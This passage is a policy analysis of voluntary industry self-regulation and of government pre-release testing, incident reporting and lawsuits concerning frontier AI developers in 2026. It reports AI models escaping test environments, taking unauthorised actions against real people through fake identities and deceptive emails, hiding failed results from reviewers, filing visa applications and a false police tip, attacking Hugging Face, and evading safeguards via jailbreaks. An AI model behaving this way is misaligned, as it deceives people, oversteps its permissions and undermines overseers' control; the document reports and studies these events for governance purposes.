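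The choice of comparison makes a large difference. The table shows how much releases of the 17 chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995 in four sets of data from Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*

| Who is compared | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 368 publicly owned companies | 42.4% | 43.6% |
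| 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| 8,583 plants, whatever their parent company did | 50.9% | 38.6% |

Plants that joined the programme differed from the others in size, location and past pollution, so the apparent benefit in the first and last rows may not be due to the programme. Vidovic and Khanna adjusted for these differences and for each plant's earlier releases. In the sample of 2,034 plants, they found no significant effect in two of their three main models. The third, which also accounted for government inspections, showed lower releases at plants that joined. In the larger sample, none of the models showed a significant effect.

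The comparison of 2,034 plants may understate the programme's effect. If a company joined and then cut pollution at all its plants, including those that had made no commitment, the two groups would look alike even though the promise had worked. The larger sample partly avoids this problem because it includes plants whose parent companies never joined.

Other researchers still defend the programme. Using similar data on individual plants, Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* found that participants were 38% more likely to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source. Innes and Sam also found that pollution fell, but in their account regulators rewarded participants with less scrutiny, an incentive that EPA did not advertise.

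33/50 probably hastened some cuts, but far fewer than the headline figure suggests. Vidovic and Khanna mention another possible cause. Shortly before it sent the letters, EPA had begun publishing every plant's releases, including those of companies that refused to join, and these companies may have cut pollution to avoid embarrassment.

### Ohio's invitation

A smaller programme suggests one reason companies may improve without signing anything. In September 2007 Ohio's environmental agency, embarrassed by the state's high ranking for toxic pollution, invited 100 of its biggest polluters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative. Forty-four joined, along with nine uninvited plants. Each chose its own five-year goal and promised annual reports. All 53 reported in the first year, but only 42 did in the second.

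Griffiths and colleagues matched participants with similar plants that had not joined and compared air emissions before and after the programme began. Plants that had received an invitation cut their emissions significantly, whether or not they accepted. A company that gets a letter from a regulator learns that officials have noticed it, and this may matter more than the promise. The biggest polluters also had the most to cut, which could explain part of the result. Joining did seem to help with emissions that the Clean Air Act already regulated, since participants reduced those significantly more than non-participants did.

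The wider record is mixed. In the studies that Griffiths and colleagues review, members of the EPA's Climate Wise programme did better for only a year or two. Companies that reported to a voluntary federal register of greenhouse gases increased their emissions while others reduced theirs. Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) describes an analysis by Darnall and Sides that pooled nine earlier studies. Darnall explained the shortfall by saying that companies outside a programme may set themselves stronger goals than it requires.

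### England's Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations in England promised to help people eat better, drink less, exercise more and stay healthy at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, said partnership would achieve "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By May 2017 the deal had 776 partners. Some pledges were precise. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* lists one to put alcohol units, official drinking guidelines and a pregnancy warning on more than 80% of products by December 2013.

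*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) brought together the results of an independent evaluation of the deal. The researchers had no comparison group and no measurements from before the deal, so they could not estimate its effect on health. Instead, they examined what each partner reported doing and judged whether the deal was likely to have prompted it. They also reviewed the evidence on whether such actions work and interviewed the people involved.

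Most partners had promised things they were already doing. The deal had probably brought about only 11% of the actions on alcohol, and it might have encouraged 26% of those on food. The figures were 15% for physical activity and 7% for health at work. These percentages depend on the evaluators' judgment about what companies would have done without the deal, but the companies' own accounts also suggest that many pledges described existing practice. One business interviewee guessed that 99% of a long list of pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway".

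The pledges were weak largely because the companies helped to write them. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal, and 11 of the 15 on its alcohol network. The companies preferred to give customers information, which rarely changes what people eat or drink. Restricting marketing and changing prices work better but could reduce sales. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, withdrew from the alcohol network before the launch because they thought the industry's interests were coming first.

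Some food companies told the press they would prefer regulation, because competitors could benefit from the deal without promising anything. Careful AI developers have the same complaint about their rivals.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, watch people work and grade what they see. The institute then tells chief executives how their plants compare with everyone else's, which can be humiliating for those at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can make a plant's insurance more expensive.

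The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But he gave much of the credit to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses the plants, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

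Rees's evidence is less conclusive than that of the pollution studies. Every operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the commission tightened its own rules after the accident. His account shows convincingly how peer inspection put pressure on managers, but it cannot separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of regulation.

### Inspections and explicit threats

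Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep their promises. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, and examined whether those that committed to police themselves later complied better with the law.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

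The second finding fits the earlier point that a company that signs only to prevent a law gains most by then doing nothing. Short and Toffel argue that heavy-handed threats can also undermine a company's own sense that it should behave well. Alternatively, the companies that sign without a threat may be the ones that already meant to improve.

Unlike a threat, routine inspection continues after a company signs and also applies to its competitors. In the earlier model, inspection raises the chance that someone will notice a broken promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

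### What the stronger programmes had in common

| Programme | Who set the goals | Who checked | What a company risked by doing little | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Each company | The company itself | Gentle pressure from other members | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| 33/50 | EPA, for the country as a whole | Anyone, using compulsory emissions reports | Bad publicity | Disputed; probably a modest effect |
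| Responsibility Deal | Groups that industry dominated | Mostly the company itself | Almost nothing | Most actions were already under way |
| INPO | The institute | Inspectors from outside the plant | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Probably a large effect, but no comparison group |

The clearest difference is whether outsiders can find out what a company is doing. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes have impartial checks, often by third parties. Checks alone are not enough, since 33/50 had excellent data and it is still uncertain how much the programme achieved. King adds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. Trade associations can rarely discipline members themselves, because antitrust law limits how far competitors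 may punish one another.

Companies must also promise something new. The Responsibility Deal most obviously failed to ensure this, and the early baseline for 33/50 caused a milder version of the same problem. Knai and colleagues recommend specific targets with deadlines, independent monitoring and a check that each action goes beyond what the company had already planned. Officials can make that check at little expense by recording what each company does on the day before it signs.

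### How far these conditions hold for AI

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and any one of them could discredit the rest. Small groups find it easier to cooperate, because one or two large members may care enough about the outcome to do more than their share. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) covered every US nuclear operator, while Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the White House accord and Chinese developers were never part of it. Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear operators, so a company lost little by teaching another to run a reactor more safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and may be reluctant to explain a safety technique that also makes their models more useful.

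AI changes quickly, which makes it harder to write a good promise. EPA used one list of 17 chemicals for the whole of 33/50, but a list of dangerous AI capabilities may be out of date within months. King recommends forums in which members can negotiate new rules as a programme changes, and the regular meetings that the accord requires could serve this purpose. But companies may use this flexibility, as members of Responsible Care did, to choose goals they can easily meet. A promise to let outsiders test every new model before release would keep its meaning better than a promise to run one particular test.

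The AI catastrophe that governments most want to prevent has not happened, so progress can't be measured the way it can with pounds of toxic waste. Inspectors could instead judge how AI companies operate, as INPO's inspectors do at nuclear plants, where meltdowns are also rare. They could count how often agents break out of test environments and check how quickly staff respond. They would have to interpret the numbers carefully, because a company that monitors its agents well will find more incidents than one that hardly looks. King and Lenox similarly worried that chemical companies that reported their releases accurately would look worse than those that didn't.

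Nuclear engineers know in some detail what a safe reactor looks like, but AI developers have no comparable knowledge of how to make a model reliable, as AISI warned Burnham. An inspector can therefore confirm that an AI company follows its own procedures but cannot be sure that the procedures are good enough.

The largest gap is the lack of a comparable regulator. INPO could take a stubborn operator's case to a commission with the power to close the plant. The accord's external auditors can't do the same at the federal level, because neither CAISI nor Trump's task force has comparable powers. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but a fine is a much smaller threat than a shutdown. Insurers could supply some of the pressure, as they do in nuclear power, if developers needed cover that depended on passing an inspection. American law requires nuclear operators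 to carry insurance, but it does not require AI developers to insure against a catastrophe.

Short and Toffel's finding about firms with poor compliance records is more worrying for AI than for air pollution, because careful AI developers cannot make up for a reckless one. The evidence from air pollution suggests that the reckless developer is the least likely to keep a voluntary promise.

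## Voluntary testing and incident reporting to governments

Voluntary programmes in other industries worked better when outsiders could see what companies were doing. But neither the British government nor the US federal government has a general legal right to inspect a frontier model before its release, so officials have to persuade the developer to give them access. In return, they can offer free expert testing and sometimes knowledge that a company can't get elsewhere, such as what foreign hackers are trying to do.

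### How a voluntary test works

A test usually begins with a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on what each side intends to do. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then officials had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's plans for AI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). AISI tests many of the same models under its own voluntary arrangements, and the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing.

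How much testers can learn depends on which version of the model they receive. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that under the 2026 agreements developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A finished product may refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus even though the underlying model could provide the instructions. Testers need the model without safeguards to measure what someone who stole its weights could do with it, and they also need the finished product to measure how well the safeguards hold.

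In their first joint test, the American and British institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They published their results that November. They tested its knowledge of biology, its hacking skills, its ability to write software and do AI research, and its safeguards. In one set of tasks, the model had to improve a machine-learning system. It averaged 57 on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 100 (the best human result), while the best comparison model averaged 48. American testers also tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and most of them worked.

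The institutes warned that they had worked with limited time and resources. The public learned of the jailbreaks about four weeks after Anthropic began selling the model. Other companies' safeguards were similarly weak, but customers would still have wanted this information on the first day.

Testing more capable models can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet during cybersecurity tests and turned off some of their main safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software.

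AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours but could not fully explain why the models had left the test environment. It published an account of the incident and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring. The episode was embarrassing for AISI, which had made much the same mistake as the companies it tests. It also showed that these models would deceive strangers to finish a task, which a written exam would have missed.

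Developers don't have to act on these findings. They often do when the fix is easy, because they want to hear about flaws from officials before criminals find them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that nobody disclosed. A developer can fix a jailbreak in days, but fixing an unreliable model might require months of new training. AISI could report that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers, but it had no power to make OpenAI fix the problem.

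### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave the US national security agencies a larger part in testing AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). One of these agencies is the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks. Its director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

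A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, particularly to protect critical infrastructure. This early access is the scheme's most practical benefit. If a new model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital's defenders can use it to find and repair them before attackers have the same tool. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs.

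The 30-day limit on the review was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that 30 days is a maximum, not a waiting period. The period comes before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be some time before the public launch. A company can decline to take part, or release its model while officials are still testing it, and the order explicitly creates no power to require a licence.

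The government did have other powers, and that month the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline. Later in June, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

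OpenAI described its agreement as voluntary, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best products and had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime", in remarks quoted by Nolan. That term describes Anthropic's experience fairly well, but it is an exaggeration for Google, which apparently shared its models without resisting.

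The government is known to have reviewed these models by early September:

| Model | What happened | How voluntary it was |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export controls in June; Anthropic then strengthened security with the government before making them available again | Not voluntary |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Limited release at the government's request, then a public launch on 9 July | Voluntary in form |
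| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google gave the government access before release, as it disclosed on 21 July | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Astra | Government review before release | Voluntary |

Only the Astra review became public after the framework was finished. Sam Altman confirmed it in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and called it a "productive process". Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for hacking ability, so the review covered at least one of the models that mattered most. Neither OpenAI nor the government published the findings.

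### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to turn its outline into a working framework. They met the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with a group that also included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that the government would not publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

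Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings. According to attendees cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies conduct each review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

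Employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would cover the use of unreleased models inside the company, which most rules do not. Taking part would then be a much greater burden, since the company might lose a month of research with its best model.

A public list of the hacking tasks that mark a model as dangerous would let developers train their models to stay just below the threshold. That justifies classifying the benchmark, as the order does, but not hiding who conducts the reviews or which companies may take part. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

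Smaller companies had a more commercial complaint. Many did not know whether they could submit a model or what a review would involve. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left these developers out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from left and right had asked for the framework to be published.

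The exclusion also spares open developers the cost and delay of a review. Whether it helps or hurts them overall depends on how much buyers value official testing, which nobody has measured. The exclusion is harder to justify on security grounds, because the Chinese developers that worry Washington most, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release many of their models openly. A government can test those models without permission once they are public, but by then it can't give defenders a head start.

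### The visa applications

Testing a model before release won't reveal everything it does inside the company or after launch, so governments also want to hear about accidents. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had applied for American visas. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the model had submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. Officials had not processed any of them, and the model had not broken into any system. Separately, an Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

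The harm was small, but the application from May went unnoticed for about four months, until Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The government appears to have learned of the applications only because Anthropic reported them. A model that can fill in an official form without anyone noticing could do the same with a more consequential one.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October. Its leaders told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, and called this "a critical national security obligation" that was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

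The source of the obligation is unclear. The leaders cited the accord, but none of its four layers of checks requires a company to tell the government anything. The leaders also named no penalty for failing to report, as Curi and colleagues point out. A company that ignored the demand might still face export controls or lose government contracts, so the demand has some force even without a legal basis. Some states do require reporting by law.

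The reporting system that defence undersecretary Emil Michael is to build should give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan. How well it works will depend largely on what he counts as an incident. If every successful jailbreak qualifies, officials will receive far more reports than they can read, but a definition limited to serious damage would have excluded the visa forms. Agreeing on a definition can take years. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 and that four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

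The government also has to avoid punishing companies for honest reporting. Anthropic reported its own model and received a public statement about its "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. The next company may conclude that it is safer not to look hard for problems. American aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The aviation regulator also usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. Michael's department is a less neutral recipient than NASA because it buys AI from the companies that would report to it.

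Reporting did lead to some improvement in this case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed how it evaluates models. The company might have done so anyway, but other developers could learn from the mistake only because Anthropic and the government made it public.

### What each side gains

Governments gain people who know how to test AI, a skill that is hard to learn from published papers. CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. AISI was able to write its letter to Burnham in November partly because its researchers had spent years examining unreleased models. Early access also gives officials time to prepare for capabilities that attackers will soon have.

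Companies gain free testing and a better reputation. Tech Times suggests that banks, hospitals and defence contractors may trust a model more if federal experts have examined it. Developers also gain influence over the rules. The three companies that commented on the draft framework knew what the government was planning before their competitors did, and officials who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposal that CAISI develop its testing methods with the companies whose models it tests.

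Voluntary testing and incident reporting are probably worthwhile for both developers and governments while their interests align. Both want to know whether a model will help criminals attack a power station. They are more likely to disagree about whether to delay an expensive model's release by another three months, and a company has the most reason to stop cooperating during such a disagreement.

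### How the arrangement can fail

Either the government or the company can end voluntary access, and so far American politics has disrupted testing more visibly than any company has. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Transformer adds that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models just before the export controls, but that its findings had little influence on the decision.

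Officials can also withhold test results from the public. In June they told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without those reports, customers and legislators can't tell whether a model passed, failed or was never reviewed. Officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. This could give the staff's findings more weight in government, but it also makes it easier for politicians to suppress an awkward one.

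Thirty days is a short time to test for the most important dangers. Testers can run hundreds of hacking tasks in that time, but they may need much longer to learn whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored. The framework's preference for nearly finished models makes this worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July included an unreleased model in an internal evaluation, so a review shortly before launch would have come too late. The order's benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model with dangerous capabilities in biology could fall outside it.

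CAISI has only about 30 staff, according to CNN. The better-funded AISI has more than three times as many. If five developers each released a major model every two months and each review took 30 days, CAISI would always have two or three models to examine at once, as well as its research and its work on foreign models. Some officials would prefer the NSA to do the testing, but others told CNN that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the job.

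### Whether expertise has to come first

A good argument against making voluntary testing compulsory is that a law can force a company to hand over a model without making officials understand it. OpenAI, for example, proposed a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, with a deadline after which the developer could release the model even if CAISI had not finished. According to Khan's analysis, an understaffed CAISI would regularly miss the deadline, so the requirement would achieve very little. There are also no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, so a law requiring such tests today would demand something nobody knows how to do properly.

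This is a strong argument for starting with voluntary tests, but a weaker one for continuing without a law. AISI probably would not have become so capable so quickly if Britain had waited for legislation. But officials can also learn from compulsory tests, and they would learn more because those tests would include companies that would otherwise refuse. CAISI has had agreements with developers since 2024 and still has about 30 staff. AISI grew much larger with equally voluntary access, so the American shortage of testers is mainly due to low government spending on them.

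## How a voluntary promise can become legally enforceable

A government that can't order a company to delay a model may still be able to punish it for misrepresenting how it tests its models. Pledges to governments are rarely contracts, since the companies usually get nothing definite in return. But existing laws against deception and negligence apply to AI developers too, and legislators have begun to turn some of the pledges into statutes.

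Four kinds of existing American law could reach a broken promise:

| Legal route | Who can act | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in some states, private parties | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A misleading statement about something important to investors and, in many cases, intent or recklessness |
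| Government contracts | The agency that bought the product, the Justice Department or a whistleblower | A breach of the contract, or a knowingly false claim for payment |
| Negligence | Someone the company harmed | A lack of reasonable care that caused the harm |

### Promises to customers

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It has long treated a broken public promise as deception, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. An AI developer might therefore break one safety promise without paying anything, though the next breach could be very expensive.

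On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) adds that the investigation began in the summer, concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, and will include a request for information from METR. The FTC has not named the conduct it is examining, so the investigation may be unrelated to the companies' promises to governments.

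A deception case about catastrophic risk would be harder than one about privacy. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and someone who chooses a chatbot for its price and accuracy may not care how well the developer guards its model weights. FTC chair Ferguson would also have to act against companies whose cooperation he needs as a vice-chair of Trump's task force.

### California's suit against OpenAI

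State attorneys general have similar powers, and California's Rob Bonta has used his against OpenAI. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that he opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed the company at the end of September. He sued in mid-November, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations.

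The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws, neither of which mentions AI. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards from experimental models and ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. If a court accepts this argument, a company's general assurances about safety could become legally risky even if it never promised a government anything.

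The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

Bonta's second claim is public nuisance, meaning that OpenAI interfered with a right that the whole community shares (Associated Press, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). California cities and counties won a public nuisance case against makers of lead paint, largely because the makers had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The makers agreed to pay $305 million in 2019. Bonta similarly argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI could answer that lead paint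 stays on a wall for decades, whereas this attack ended after two and a half days. The state's best reply is probably that OpenAI still runs the same kind of experiments.

Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and on 28 September its attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. The injunction would impose much stricter outside checks than the companies accepted at the White House the next day.

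### The nonprofits' suits

Private groups can also use California's Unfair Competition Law if the practice they complain about cost them money or property. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST sued in its own name and wants a court order, not damages, although Duball described the case as a class action. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents.

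LASST says that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which makes it illegal to access a computer "knowingly and without permission". Since January 2026, another state law has barred AI developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes OpenAI's most obvious excuse, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST points out in its complaint that on 5 July OpenAI shut down a tool that agents had compromised, then resumed the tests two days later. That is fairly good evidence that OpenAI knew its test environment was leaking, but weaker evidence that it knew its agents would break into another company.

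LASST says it suffered a loss because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the attack. This may be enough, since in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group had acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. A hacked company may be reluctant to sue AI developers it depends on as customers or partners, so a promise could go unenforced even when someone has a good legal claim.

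On 12 November, four groups, including Public Citizen, filed a much more ambitious suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs were nonprofits seeking to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

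The plaintiffs use the companies' acknowledgements of catastrophic risk as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

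As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The complaint names five allegedly unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The plaintiffs will probably struggle with those two, because no American statute forbids either one and calling a technology dangerous is not an admission of breaking the law. Their case on the hacking is stronger because it involves specific incidents and specific laws. If a judge lets even that part proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents that the companies have never made public.

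### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business accurately, and investors who lose money because of a misleading statement can sue. If the statement is in the official document offering the shares, they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The SEC can also act, but it has mostly punished simpler falsehoods about AI. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The main safety suits of 2026 rely on other laws.

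Vague promises are hard to enforce this way. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected investors' claims against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published code of ethics. The court considered the code an aspiration rather than a statement of fact, and a court could view a promise to develop AI responsibly the same way. A company takes a much greater risk if it falsely states that it tested a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it.

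Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

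The prospectus is less clear about who would have to pay. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), Anthropic warned that customers and users could bring claims over its agents' actions, and that the legal framework was uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company was unsure how far its contracts would protect it.

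Such warnings make it harder for investors to complain later that nobody told them, but they don't protect the company completely. In a case about Facebook's handling of user data, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that a company may mislead investors if it describes a danger as hypothetical when the harm has already happened. An AI company that warns that its agents "could" break into other systems should therefore mention the times they did.

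Warnings to investors can also help people who sue for other reasons. Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November, and two days later the nonprofits quoted its passage on insurance in their complaint. The State of AI, a commentary site, had predicted that a frank prospectus would give plaintiffs' lawyers material to use against the company.

### Terms in government contracts

A government can make a promise binding by putting it in a contract. An agency that buys a model could require the developer to follow its own published safety framework, report incidents within a day and let inspectors in. If the developer broke those terms, the agency could end the contract or sue. A company that knowingly lied about its compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, which also rewards whistleblowers who expose the fraud.

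In the best-known dispute over an AI contract, however, the American government used its buying power to weaken a developer's limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

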